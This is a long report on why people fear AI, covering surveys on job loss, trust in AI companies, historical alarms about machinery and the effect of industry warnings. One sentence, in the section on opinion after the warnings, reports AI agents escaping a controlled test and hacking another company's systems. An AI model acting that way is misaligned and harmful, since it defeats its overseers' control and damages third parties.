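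So the theory helps explain why a country fears AI doctors more than AI journalists, but explains very little about why one person is more afraid than another. Dong and colleagues did not take account of anxiety about losing jobs, which could explain a large part of the remaining differences between people. The short video introducing AI used a self-driving car, Siri and online ads as examples, so many participants may have pictured something quite different from today's chatbots.

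AI judges were the most or second most frightening prospect in all 20 countries, and people feared them much more than the judges' match scores predicted. Slovic's idea of dread may explain why, since a judge can send someone to prison and the defendant has little control over the outcome.

Average fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China. India's high score is surprising because other surveys find Indians hopeful about AI. Indians may be both hopeful and afraid, or people in some countries may choose higher numbers on any scale. In China, Japan and Turkey, the link between match scores and fear did not run in the predicted direction. The researchers also tested national income, religiosity, the rule of law and several cultural measures, but none correlated significantly with fear of AI in any of the six jobs. With only 20 countries,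 they would have missed all but fairly strong relationships.

### Stories about intelligent machines

The word "robot" comes from a 1920 play, *R.U.R.*, by the Czech writer Karel Čapek. In the play, a factory makes artificial workers who take over human labor and eventually rise up and kill nearly everyone. People were watching stories about both unemployment and extinction decades before any computer could hold a conversation.

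In *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal studied 300 works of fiction and nonfiction and found four hopes, each with a matching fear. The hope of a life without work goes with the fear of becoming redundant, and the hope of power over others goes with the fear that the machines will rebel. The hope of a much longer life goes with the fear of losing one's humanity, and the hope of machines that satisfy every desire goes with the fear that people will no longer need each other. Cave and Dihal argue that control determines whether the hope or the fear in each pair comes true.

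They and Kate Coughlan then asked people in Britain about these eight stories. According to a summary by Brauner and colleagues, only two, including the idea that AI would make life easier, inspired more optimism than concern. Participants also felt powerless over the development of AI, which they thought governments and companies controlled. About a quarter associated AI mainly with robots.

Stories about AI seem to differ between countries, but that doesn't establish that films made people afraid. Brauner and colleagues describe a comparison of newspaper articles about the match in which the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a champion at the board game Go. Chinese papers presented the program as unthreatening more often than American papers did. But the comparison covered only 57 articles, and journalists may have been reflecting their readers' views as much as shaping them. Haslam suggests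 that people may warm to AI more easily in cultures where objects can have a spirit or soul. This idea is often used to explain Japan's friendliness to robots, but it can't easily explain why people in Turkey are just as relaxed about AI.

Timing is a bigger problem for the theory that fiction makes people fear AI. *The Terminator* came out in 1984, but American concern about AI jumped in 2023. Old films can't explain that sudden change, although they may have given people ideas about what could go wrong once ChatGPT made the subject feel urgent. Fiction probably influences which dangers people imagine more than how many people worry.

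### Earlier alarms about machinery

Fear of machines at work is much older than AI. Between 1811 and 1816, English textile workers known as Luddites smashed the machines that threatened their livelihoods. In 1821 the economist David Ricardo, who had thought machinery was good for everyone, concluded that it could hurt workers. John Maynard Keynes warned of "technological unemployment" in 1930, and in 1964 the US government set up a commission to study automation.

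In *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (2015), Joel Mokyr, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth reviewed this record and found that people had worried about machines making work dehumanizing as well as scarce. The prediction of lasting mass unemployment failed each time. People could see which jobs a machine would destroy, but they couldn't foresee the products and occupations that would come later, just as an English weaver in 1811 couldn't have imagined working as an electrician.

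Calestous Juma, a Kenyan scholar of innovation, argued in *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016) that people who fight new technologies mostly fear losing income, status or a way of life, and that novelty itself bothers them much less. American dairy farmers campaigned for taxes on margarine because it competed with butter. In 1942, the American musicians' union stopped its members from making records because recorded music was replacing live bands.

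Juma's view conflicts somewhat with Slovic's, in which unfamiliarity is itself a source of fear. In the United States, concern has not faded as AI has become ordinary, though it should have if novelty were the main problem. The share of Americans who expect fewer jobs has grown, and concern has risen sharply among adults under 30, who are rarely thought to fear new technology but have their whole careers ahead of them. This evidence fits Juma's view better, though AI changes so quickly that it may never have become familiar.

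Those who think today's fear is exaggerated can point to two centuries of failed predictions. The usual reply is that earlier machines each took over a limited kind of work, so people could move to work the machines couldn't do. Farm workers went into factories, and later generations went into offices. AI can write, calculate, program and give advice, so it is less obvious where office workers would go. AI might also learn any new occupation about as fast as people do. Dong and colleagues similarly contrast AI with nuclear power, genetically modified food and 5G networks, which frightened people for other reasons and could never have filled a human role.

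The reply identifies a real difference, but AI that can do part of many jobs can't necessarily do all of any one job. Respondents to Friis and Riley's survey also wanted humans to keep some work even if AI became better at it. History gives fairly good reason to doubt that work will run out altogether, but it is much less comforting for someone about to lose a job. The pay of Britain's handloom weavers fell for decades as power looms spread, and many weavers died before families like theirs benefited from mechanization.

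## How personal use, trust and public warnings affect fear

People with similar backgrounds can feel very differently about AI. Surveys link some of that difference to whether people use AI and whether they trust the companies behind it. Public warnings may also matter, especially since several of the most prominent have come from people who build AI.

### The Anthropic Public Record

The largest American survey on these questions comes from Anthropic, a company that sells AI. In June 2026, it published the first results of a series called the Anthropic Public Record (Anthropic, 2026). YouGov surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over from its online panel between November 1 and December 11, 2025, with quotas for age, gender, education and race in every state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico.

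YouGov aimed for about 1,000 people in most states, whatever their population, so it had to weight responses from large states much more heavily than those from small ones. This weighting raises the national margin of error to 0.6 points, compared with about 0.4 for a simple random sample of the same size. Both margins are small, and the usual doubts about opt-in panels matter more, especially because the panels miss people who aren't online, and those people are unlikely to use AI much.

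Respondents saw a list of 20 possible harms, picked the ones that concerned them personally, and rated their worry on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted everyone above the lowest point as "worried." By that definition, 64% worried about job loss, 56% about people becoming unable to think for themselves, and 52% about misinformation. The other 17 harms each worried at least a quarter of respondents, but none worried a majority.

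This definition is broad. In May, a smaller poll by YouGov (2026) asked Americans how worried they were about AI's effect on the jobs that they and their families depend on. It found 25% very worried, 26% somewhat worried, 25% slightly worried and 24% not worried at all. By Anthropic's definition, 76% were worried, but only a third of them were very worried. Anthropic's 64% likewise includes many people who are only mildly worried.

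Job loss was the top worry in every state and in both parties. The share of people worried about it ranged from 57% in Mississippi to 71% in Iowa, and was 67% among Democrats and 62% among Republicans. People with postgraduate degrees were nearly ten percentage points more likely to be worried than people with a high school education or less. Worry was lower in households with children (59%) than in those without (66%), which is surprising, since parents have more people depending on their wages.

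Anthropic has an interest in how these results look, and it uses them to introduce its own policy proposals. Some findings are awkward for it, such as how few people trust AI companies. Its finding that regular users of AI worry less deserves more scrutiny, because it suits a company that wants more regular users.

### Whether using AI reassures people

Among people who use AI at work every day, 54% worry about job loss, compared with 70% of people who don't use AI at all. Anthropic suggests that users may have learned how to make AI help with their work, or may have noticed its limitations. But people who were less worried to begin with may be more likely to take up AI, or users may have safer jobs.

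The pattern across different fears supports the idea that calmer people are more likely to adopt AI. Worry about losing the ability to think is also 16 points lower among daily work users (46%) than among people who never use AI at work (62%), although the two fears have little to do with each other. About 6% of Americans use AI every day both at work and at home, and they are less worried than the general public about every harm listed, including terrorism, a fear that drafting emails with a chatbot seems unlikely to reduce. Nearly two-thirds of these heavy users say they take up new technology early, compared with 30% of the public. Anthropic thinks their lower worry probably comes from the outlook of early adopters.

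The gaps are larger in other polls. In one YouGov poll, 17% of people who used AI at least weekly expected it to have a negative effect on society, compared with 50% of everyone else. In March, YouGov (2026) reported that 62% of people who had seen AI used but had never used it themselves expected negative effects, compared with 47% of all Americans. Many people in this group have presumably chosen not to use AI, since they have some idea of what it does and free chatbots are easy to find.

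Safer jobs seem a weaker explanation, at least as far as education is concerned. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), based on online polling of more than 10,000 Americans, found that 65% of people with postgraduate degrees had used a chatbot, compared with 46% of people without a college degree. Highly educated people use AI more and, in Anthropic's survey, also worry more about jobs, so the gap between users and non-users would probably be wider than 16 points if both groups had the same education. Seniority could still matter. A partner and a trainee at a law firm may both have law degrees and use the same software, but the trainee has more reason to wonder whether the firm will keep hiring trainees.

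Young people use AI much more than old people but aren't noticeably calmer about it, which suggests that experience isn't very reassuring. In the Civiqs data, 68% of adults aged 18 to 34 had used a chatbot, compared with 28% of those 65 and over, yet 67% of the younger group and 64% of the older group didn't trust AI to be safe. In May, CBS News (2026) found that younger Americans were somewhat less likely to expect job cuts, and suggested familiarity as a reason. But a month later Pew surveyed a random sample and found under-30s about as pessimistic as people aged 30 to 64, and more pessimistic than people over 65.

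Changes over time offer another rough test of whether using AI reassures people. According to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026. If use caused the whole 33-point gap in YouGov's poll, making another 14% of the public regular users should have cut negative views by about five points (0.14 × 33). Instead, Gallup found that the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. Use may still have reassured some people, since other events could have worsened opinion by more than use improved it, and someone who has tried AI once or twice isn't a regular user.

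An experiment can separate these explanations by randomly choosing who uses the tool. In *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence* (2023), Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks like those they did at work, and introduced a random half of them to ChatGPT. The people with ChatGPT finished about 40% faster and produced better work. Their excitement and concern about AI both rose for a while. This makes sense, because someone who sees the tool do her work quickly learns that it is useful to her and might also be useful to her employer.

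The experiment took place when ChatGPT was new and most people had never seen anything like it. Months of daily use might have a different effect. To measure that, researchers would need to give randomly chosen workers an AI tool and survey them for about a year. On the present evidence, most of the gap between users and non-users probably existed before the users started using AI.

Less worry doesn't mean less risk, either. Anthropic asked people how much disruption they would feel if AI became unavailable tomorrow. About a fifth of those who worried about becoming dependent on AI expected significant disruption, compared with about a third of those who didn't worry about it. The people who didn't worry were, if anything, more dependent. Someone who hands more and more of her job to a chatbot could be just as unworried about losing that job.

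### How distrust makes a capable technology frightening

Only 15% of Americans in Anthropic's survey trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. That was the lowest figure for any institution on the list:

| Institution | Trusted to make decisions about AI |
|---|---|
| Independent experts | 43% |
| Federal government | 20% |
| International bodies | 20% |
| State and local government | 19% |
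| AI companies | 15% |

Polls about the leaders of AI companies get similar results to polls about the companies themselves. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University found that 45% of Americans had no trust at all in these leaders, 29% had "not so much," and 3% had a lot.

Distrust can change the meaning of good news about AI. Suppose two workers agree about exactly what a new model can do, but disagree about whether whoever controls it will use it in their interest. Each could work out what to expect roughly like this:

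expected effect = capability × (p × gain − (1 − p) × loss)

where p is the chance that the technology works in that person's favor. Take the gain and the loss to be equally large. If capability is 10 and the trusting worker puts p at 60%, she expects an effect of 10 × (0.6 − 0.4) = +2. The distrustful worker puts it at 40% and expects −2. If the model becomes twice as capable, their expectations move to +4 and −4. Every improvement makes the first worker happier and the second more afraid, though neither has learned anything new about the other's reasons.

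The numbers are invented, but something like this could explain why people who are impressed by AI often don't want it near their work. In Anthropic's survey, 75% said AI was at least as good as humans at research, but nearly half wanted no AI involvement in their own work on tasks such as research and data analysis. Across the 14 tasks on the list, people were more willing to accept AI where they thought it more competent, so capability itself doesn't put them off.

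For job loss, employers matter more than AI companies, since employers decide whom to lay off. One respondent told Civiqs that AI wasn't frightening, but "Capitalists who want to replace workers with it do scare me." Other respondents thought companies put profit ahead of safety. When Quinnipiac asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about AI agents doing harm on their own, 52% chose humans and 33% chose AI agents. Gallup found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell over the same year that more people came to think AI did more harm than good.

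That timing fits the idea that distrust produces fear, but fear could equally produce distrust, because people who think AI is dangerous have a reason to resent the firms building it. The heavy users in Anthropic's survey were also more trusting of every institution on the list, so a trusting temperament might explain both their use of AI and their lower fear of it.

The policies people want for AI suggest that they don't expect to trust anyone soon. A fifth trust the federal government to make decisions about AI, but 71% want government involved in its development and regulation. Holding companies legally liable for harm was the most popular way to make AI benefit humanity, with 47% putting it in their top three. This makes sense if people doubt companies' motives, because the threat of a lawsuit gives even a selfish company a reason to be careful.

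### Three warnings

Some of the most widely reported warnings about AI have come from people who make or sell it. In May 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the news site Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. Although the forecast was a warning to graduates looking for work, employers could also read it as a sign that Anthropic's products might soon save them money on wages.

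In February 2026 an essay by the AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer went viral. It compared the moment to the start of the Covid pandemic and suggested that people prepare to lose their jobs. Chilson and Frazier (2026) called the essay irresponsible in *Something big is happening in AI*. Both hold positions at the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank. They agreed with Shumer that AI could now complete long, complex tasks at great speed, but accused him of contradicting himself. He complained that a very small number of people were shaping the future, then described building whole apps from a few sentences of instructions, which they said anyone else could do. They argued that AI gives ordinary people power, including the power to start a business, and that frightening people makes them miss the chance.

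Chilson and Frazier have a point about access, but they and Shumer are talking about different kinds of power. A bookkeeper can use a chatbot to build an app, but she has no say in whether her employer replaces her with a chatbot. Chilson and Frazier also give no evidence that Shumer's essay frightened anyone, beyond saying that a comparison with a deadly pandemic was bound to. They note that Shumer later said he hadn't meant to scare people.

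The most widely spread warning was about extinction. In the second week of September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026), his main worry was AI that could improve itself without human help. According to BetaKit's *Are AI labs "gambling with our lives"?*, he added that the people building AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. The post had 159 million views when Newton (2026) wrote about it a few days later in *The AI safety vibe shift*.

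Other industry leaders then added to the alarm. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on keeping AI under control, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Amodei published a long essay urging the leading American companies to slow down together, and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, describes a surge of public attention that began with Coxon's post and grew when the chief executives joined in.

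### Opinion before and after the warnings

If these messages had frightened many people, polls that asked the same question before and after them should show a rise in fear. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) covers one such poll, which Ipsos ran in the week after Coxon's resignation. Quinnipiac also repeated a question from March, and Civiqs polled throughout the months around Amodei's forecast.

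| Warning | Pollster and question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei on jobs, May 2025 | Civiqs: share who trust AI to be safe, minus share who don't | −43 points (April) | −46 points (August) |
| Coxon on extinction, September 2026 | Reuters/Ipsos: AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (August) | 39% (September) |
| Coxon on extinction, September 2026 | Quinnipiac University: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March) | 53% (September) |

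The changes are small and don't all go the same way. Reuters reported its 39% as a new high, but the question was first asked in March 2026. The poll has a margin of error of 3 points. If the August poll's was similar, the margin on the difference is about 4 points, so the rise could be due to chance. Even a real rise would be small for such a heavily covered story. In the same poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed news of AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. If that news caused the whole rise, it changed the answers of only about 4 in 100 people who followed it.

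The effect of Shumer's essay is harder to check. In a YouGov (2026) poll on February 13–16, shortly before Chilson and Frazier's reply, 63% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs available, not significantly different from the previous September. Some respondents may not have come across the essay yet, so the result is weak evidence of its eventual effect.

A bigger limitation of the polls in the table is that none of them covered the danger described in the warning. Amodei's forecast was about jobs, while Civiqs asked about safety. Coxon wrote about extinction, and someone could become afraid of that without changing their mind about AI in daily life. In a poll for *Politico* about a week after Coxon resigned, about two-thirds of Americans thought there was at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 17% were almost certain that it could (Landymore,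 2026). The headline of Landymore's article, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, overstates this, because the poll measured what people thought was possible, not whether it terrified them. Without an earlier poll using the same wording, there is also no way to tell how many of them already thought so in August.

YouGov's reports from that month point more clearly to rising concern. The headline on its September 18–21 poll for *The Economist* was that many Americans expected big benefits from AI but that concerns were "rising quickly." In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also linked its poll to the week's warnings. If the same warnings did raise concern in both countries, American politics can't be the whole explanation. But a rise measured across several months would also include the effects of other events, such as OpenAI's AI agents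 escaping a controlled test over the summer and hacking into another company's systems.

In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) thinks Coxon's post spread when earlier resignations had not because the hacking incident and a series of striking AI results in mathematics had made the public more receptive to warnings by September. This would also explain why a comparison of opinion before and after the post finds so little change, since much of the public was already uneasy when it appeared. Gallup's eight-point rise in negative views, for example, was complete by May.

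### Whether warnings create fear or report a danger

Experiments avoid the problem of timing because researchers can show a warning to some people and not to others. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi did this with 10,800 people in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described the harm it was already doing, or emphasized its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which already worried them more.

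So warnings can create fear, at least briefly and about the danger they describe, but that doesn't mean they explain the fear of losing work. Nine months before Amodei's forecast, nearly two-thirds of Americans had already told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs. Warnings may have contributed to the rise in pessimism since then, but most of it predates his forecast.

People who think the warnings are exaggerated often point to the motives of those who give them. Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, lists reasons to be suspicious when AI companies talk about danger. Such talk can be marketing, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful. It can also help a company shift the blame if something goes wrong, or win regulations that suit it. He still argues for taking the warnings seriously.

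The public seems to agree with him. Only 26% of Americans in the *Politico* poll thought AI leaders were warning of extinction as a marketing stunt, even though about three-quarters have little or no trust in those leaders. These findings are largely compatible, because people usually discount claims that serve the speaker's interests and give more weight to claims that go against them. Coxon gave up his job, and Hubinger publicly agreed that his employer had no plan, so their statements are better evidence than a chief executive's forecast about how much work his product can do.

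These warnings are only evidence of what some well-informed people believe. Hubinger has put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a decade at more than 10%, but there are no past cases to check that number against. Employment figures, though, will eventually show whether Amodei's forecast was right. Even an accurate warning can frighten people more than it should, or about the wrong thing.

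People also react differently to the same warnings. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this possibility rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Conservatives have been exposed to the news too, and in the *Politico* poll 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate chance of AI ending humanity. Many of them apparently accept that the danger exists but aren't especially worried about it.

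## Why job loss is the leading fear

Job loss ranked first among the 20 harms in Anthropic's survey of Americans, yet most workers don't worry about AI taking their own job. They worry more about other people's work and the economy as a whole, though worry about their own jobs is rising.

### One's own job and everyone else's

*More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of American workers told Gallup they worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. Sputnik's *民调：超四分之一美国人担心因科技发展而失去工作* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the same poll, puts the 2017 figure at 13%. It also says that 1,200 adults took part, though presumably not all of them had jobs. If 600 did, and the previous year's sample was similar, the margin of error on the change would be five or six points, so the rise is probably real but its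 size is uncertain.

Far more people, 71% of adults, told Pew Research Center that AI would lead to fewer jobs in the country. But Pew asks all adults for a long-range prediction, while Gallup asks workers about a near-term worry. In June, Ipsos (2026), polling for Reuters, asked the same random sample of 4,531 adults both kinds of question on the same scale.

| Possibility | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total, before rounding |
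|---|---|---|---|
| AI will eliminate jobs in some professions | 41% | 33% | 75% |
| AI will put me or someone in my household out of work | 27% | 25% | 53% |

The gap here was 22 points, half the 44-point gap between Pew's figure and Gallup's. It was similar among Republicans (25 points) and Democrats (23 points), although Democrats were more concerned about both possibilities.

Ipsos's household question covers more people than Gallup's does. If two working partners each had a 27% chance of worrying, independently of each other, at least one would worry in 47% of such households (1 − 0.73²). The share across all households should be lower, because couples tend to share worries and many households have one worker or none. Ipsos still got 53%, perhaps because its respondents could answer "somewhat concerned," while Gallup only asks whether people worry.

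Some of the gap between personal and national worry is reasonable. If AI were certain to eliminate one job in ten, every worker should expect fewer jobs nationally, but nine in ten would keep theirs. People also know their own work better than other people's. A nurse knows how much of her day she spends lifting and calming patients, but may know little about what an accountant does.

However, people also seem to think that AI affects others more than themselves. In a British survey, 60% said that AI had harmed other people's ability to think, but only 27% said it had harmed their own. These answers were not predictions about jobs, so this tendency probably involves something more general than people's knowledge of their own work.

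### British workers, students and employers

That survey is King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026). In April 2026, the polling company Opinium questioned 2,000 members of the British public, of whom 1,215 had jobs. It also questioned 1,000 university students and 506 senior decision-makers in businesses with at least 11 employees. Among the workers, 69% worried about the economic impact of job losses caused by AI, but 38% worried about AI replacing them. The two questions had the same answer choices, and the gap was wider than in the American poll.

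| | Public | Workers | Students | Employers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about the economic impact of AI job losses | 69% | 69% | 68% | 63% |
| AI will eliminate far more jobs than it creates | 57% | 54% | 55% | 37% |
| AI will create as many jobs as it eliminates, or more | 17% | 21% | 33% | 49% |
| AI will eliminate jobs fast enough to cause civil unrest | 22% | 23% | 34% | 10% |
| Excited about new job opportunities from AI | 28% | 35% | 56% | 69% |

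Students are twice as likely as the general public to be excited about new jobs, but they are also more likely to expect unrest. Many of them will soon be looking for work, so they have a lot to gain or lose, and fewer of them answer "don't know."

Employers are the most optimistic group, but they too expect job losses to happen mostly at other organizations. Although 63% worried about the economic impact of job losses, only 45% worried about AI replacing jobs in their own organization. 59% thought it likely that AI would eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, as Amodei had predicted, but only 26% expected it to replace more than a quarter of entry-level roles in their own organization within three years. The questions cover different periods and kinds of work, so the answers don't strictly contradict each other. Still, if most employers are right about their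 own plans, many of them are probably too pessimistic about what other employers will do.

### Growth without jobs

Many people who fear job losses also expect AI to make the economy grow. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the first results of a monthly index by Axios and the polling company CivicScience, which surveyed more than 7,300 adults online in October 2026. Positive answers outnumbered negative ones by 10 percentage points on whether AI would speed up economic growth, but negative answers led by 30.4 points on whether it would create more jobs.

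Both questions are about the country, so they don't measure the gap Berkowitz describes between what people think AI will do collectively and what it will do to them individually. The results suggest that people expect the economy to produce more without needing more workers, which is a belief about who will receive the gains.

In the King's survey, 65% of the British public thought the benefits of AI would go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and only 7% thought society would share them fairly. Most also expected companies to spend their savings from AI on more AI instead of on hiring people. Even among employers, 51% expected this. An economist might reply that savings can also lower prices, which leaves customers with more to spend on other things and creates jobs in other businesses. But those jobs are harder to picture than a company replacing its staff, and they may not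 suit the people who lost the old ones.

Some people also fear that particular uses of AI will increase inequality. UC San Diego's *Americans Don't Just Fear Driverless Cars Will Crash* describes a study of 4,631 Americans by the transport researcher Behram Wali. About 85% expected taxi and delivery drivers to lose their jobs to driverless cars. More than 46% thought the cars would widen the gap between rich and poor, while about 6% thought they would narrow it.

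In Wali's data from November 2021, Americans with more education and higher incomes were more willing to ride in a driverless car, but also more likely to think that such cars would worsen inequality and disrupt jobs. So economic worry isn't always a sign of disliking the technology. *Will AI Take My Job?* (2025), a study of Latin America, also cites research in which anxiety about being replaced only weakly predicted whether people accepted AI. Wali's data predate ChatGPT by a year, so Americans already connected automation with inequality before chatbots made office workers nervous.

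### What people lose with a job

Most people get more from a job than money, which may help explain why losing work frightens them so much. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind, an AI company where Jacobs works. One-third of workers cared most about the work itself, including a sense of purpose or of contributing to society. Another 26% cared most about pay and benefits, 23% about the company of other people, and 17% about status. These shares were similar for rich and poor workers and for office and manual workers.

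Jacobs then asked people how large a guaranteed income would persuade them to quit. Most said they would leave for an income equal to their salary, but a fifth said they would stay even if offered 120% of it. The offers were hypothetical, and some who said they would stay might quit if the money were real. People who valued the work itself also asked for only modestly more than people who worked mainly for pay. The difference was about two percentage points of salary after adjusting for income, occupation and other traits, or five or six points when Jacobs included those who refused every offer.

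Still, even if only a fifth of workers feel this way, unemployment benefits or a basic income would not fully compensate those workers for losing their jobs. This could also explain why people worry about AI taking jobs in general. A retired miner whose town lost its pit may fear what happens to a place without work, even though his own pension is safe.

### Who worries about their own job

People whose work AI can do worry more about losing their jobs, so the fear reflects the actual risk to some extent. Makridis, in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, matched Gallup surveys of American workers from 2023 to early 2026 with scores for each occupation's exposure to AI. Workers in more exposed occupations were more likely to think that technology would eliminate their job within five years, and the gap began to widen in early 2026. But workers with the same exposure often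 disagreed about their prospects.

Makridis also found that people who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely to fear this as people who used it a few times a month or a few times a year. This seems to contradict Anthropic's finding that daily users at work worry less about job loss, but both results can be true. Anthropic compared daily users with people who don't use AI at all, and it didn't limit its question to workers' own jobs. Someone who uses AI every day may feel fairly relaxed about the technology but notice that it can now do most of her work. Some people may also have taken up AI because they already feared for their jobs.

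Makridis recommends better management. Workers who strongly agreed that their employer respected them, or cared about their wellbeing, were six or seven percentage points less likely to expect to lose their job to technology, a large difference given that about 19% of all workers thought this somewhat or very likely. Gallup sells management advice, so the conclusion suits its business, but the analysis followed the same workers over time, which is stronger evidence than comparing happy and unhappy workplaces. But a good manager may be a sign of a healthy company that has no plans for layoffs. If so, the workers would be right about their prospects, and training managers to be kinder would not make anyone's job safer.

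In the same surveys, worry about job loss was tied to how workers felt and acted. When workers came to think their job was at risk, they became more burned out and less satisfied, and were about four percentage points more likely to be looking for other work than when they had felt safe.

#### Education and income

In 2021, only 8% of college-educated American workers worried that technology would make their job obsolete, while workers without degrees were much more worried. By 2023, the share among the college-educated had risen to about a fifth, according to HR Dive, and Gallup found that the two groups had become about equally concerned. The timing suggests that ChatGPT made office workers fear losing their jobs to technology, as factory workers had for decades. Worry increased in both groups in 2026, according to Astro Awani's Malay-language report *Lebih suku pekerja AS bimbang hilang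 pekerjaan akibat kemajuan teknologi* (2026).

British graduate workers are now more likely than other workers to worry about AI replacing them (45% to 34% in the King's survey). But they are also more likely to be excited about AI making their job easier or more interesting (41% to 28%). Ipsos' *American workers assess AI impact* (2026) found similar optimism in the US, where nearly half of workers with a college degree thought AI would help them and improve their job, compared with a fifth of those with a high school education or less.

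These results make sense if educated people expect AI to affect them more. A lawyer can imagine a chatbot drafting her contracts, which could give her time for better work or leave her without a job, while a roofer may expect neither outcome.

Income seems to matter less. Two-thirds of workers in the Ipsos survey expected AI to make working life worse by eliminating jobs and increasing pressure on workers, and the share hardly varied by income or education. Respondents had to choose between that view and one in which AI takes over repetitive tasks, even if they expected both. Groundwork Collaborative, which campaigns on economic policy, paid for the survey.

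Jones (2026) reports in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* that American employees who use AI are more likely to already have a high-quality job than those who don't. If AI mainly helps people who already have good jobs, low-paid workers could have reason to worry even if AI can't do their jobs.

#### Age and job insecurity

Younger workers worry more about losing their own jobs. In Gallup's 2026 poll, 34% of workers aged 18 to 44 feared that technology would make their job obsolete, compared with 19% of older workers, according to Sputnik. A 60-year-old accountant may retire before AI takes over her work, while a 25-year-old has four decades of work left. But Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports that worry about someone in the household losing work to AI was spread fairly evenly by age, gender and education. Older people may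 be thinking of a younger spouse or an adult child.

Ipsos found that people without work are more likely to think AI is already hurting their line of work. Some of them may have lost their jobs because of AI, but unemployment can also make people look for something to blame. Reuters interviewed a 62-year-old freelance writer who had lost her job writing letters to officials and suspected that AI played a role. She may well be right, but people in her position rarely learn why the work stopped.

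A weak job market could also make people more afraid of AI. *Concern about finding a job is spiking* (Brown and Rothschild, 2026) cites Pew surveys in which the share of Americans who were very concerned about people being unable to find work rose from 27% in July 2022 to 48% in October 2026. The timing suggests that a bad job market didn't cause the 2023 jump in general concern about AI, because concern about finding work barely moved then. But the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose between 2024 and 2026, when more people were also worried about finding work, so either worry could have increased the other.

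### What experts expect

AI experts have been less pessimistic than the public about jobs. Pew's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared the views of the American public with those of about 1,000 people who worked on or studied AI. In 2024, 64% of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, but 39% of the experts did. The experts were also about three times as likely as the public to think AI would improve how people do their jobs.

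The experts know more about AI, but they have a stake in it, and few of them study employment. Someone who designs language models has no special knowledge of how quickly hospitals will buy them or what laid-off clerks will do next. The survey is also from 2024, before AI could do many of the longer tasks it now handles, and some of the experts have probably changed their minds.

Prominent forecasts also conflict. Amodei's 2025 warning about entry-level jobs is at one extreme, although he has since described a labor market that adapts and creates new opportunities. The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting of business and political leaders, is at the other. It expected about 90 million jobs to disappear worldwide by 2030 and about 170 million new ones to appear. In the King's survey, 56% of the British public thought Amodei's prediction likely, but only 25% believed the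 Forum's more hopeful one.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to the public, because the survey attributed all the new jobs to AI, while the Forum's total also included the effects of other changes, such as aging populations and the move to cleaner energy. People who doubted that AI alone would create so many jobs therefore weren't disagreeing with the Forum's forecast.

British people may underestimate how many jobs AI will affect. They guessed that 35% of workers were in jobs with tasks that AI could perform or improve, while the International Monetary Fund estimated 70%, according to King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026). But the 70% includes jobs AI will make easier as well as jobs it will eliminate.

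### The labor market so far

American employers have laid off few people by historical standards. Brown and Rothschild report that new claims for unemployment benefits had stayed below 200,000 for a month by mid-October 2026, which has rarely happened since the 1960s. Unemployment was 4.0% in November, although the number of jobs fell by 6,000 (HRD America, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, December 2026).

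Companies sometimes give AI as the reason for layoffs. The investment bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 such layoffs from May 2023 to October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month. The true number of layoffs caused by AI could be higher or lower. A company that hired too many people may blame AI because that sounds better to investors, while another may replace staff with AI without saying so.

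Hiring is much weaker. In September 2026, Americans put their chance of finding a new job within three months of losing one at 46%, close to the lowest the Federal Reserve Bank of New York has recorded. AI can reduce employment without layoffs by leading firms to hire fewer people. If a firm that usually hires ten trainees a year hires only four, six people stay unemployed or work elsewhere, and layoff figures don't count them.

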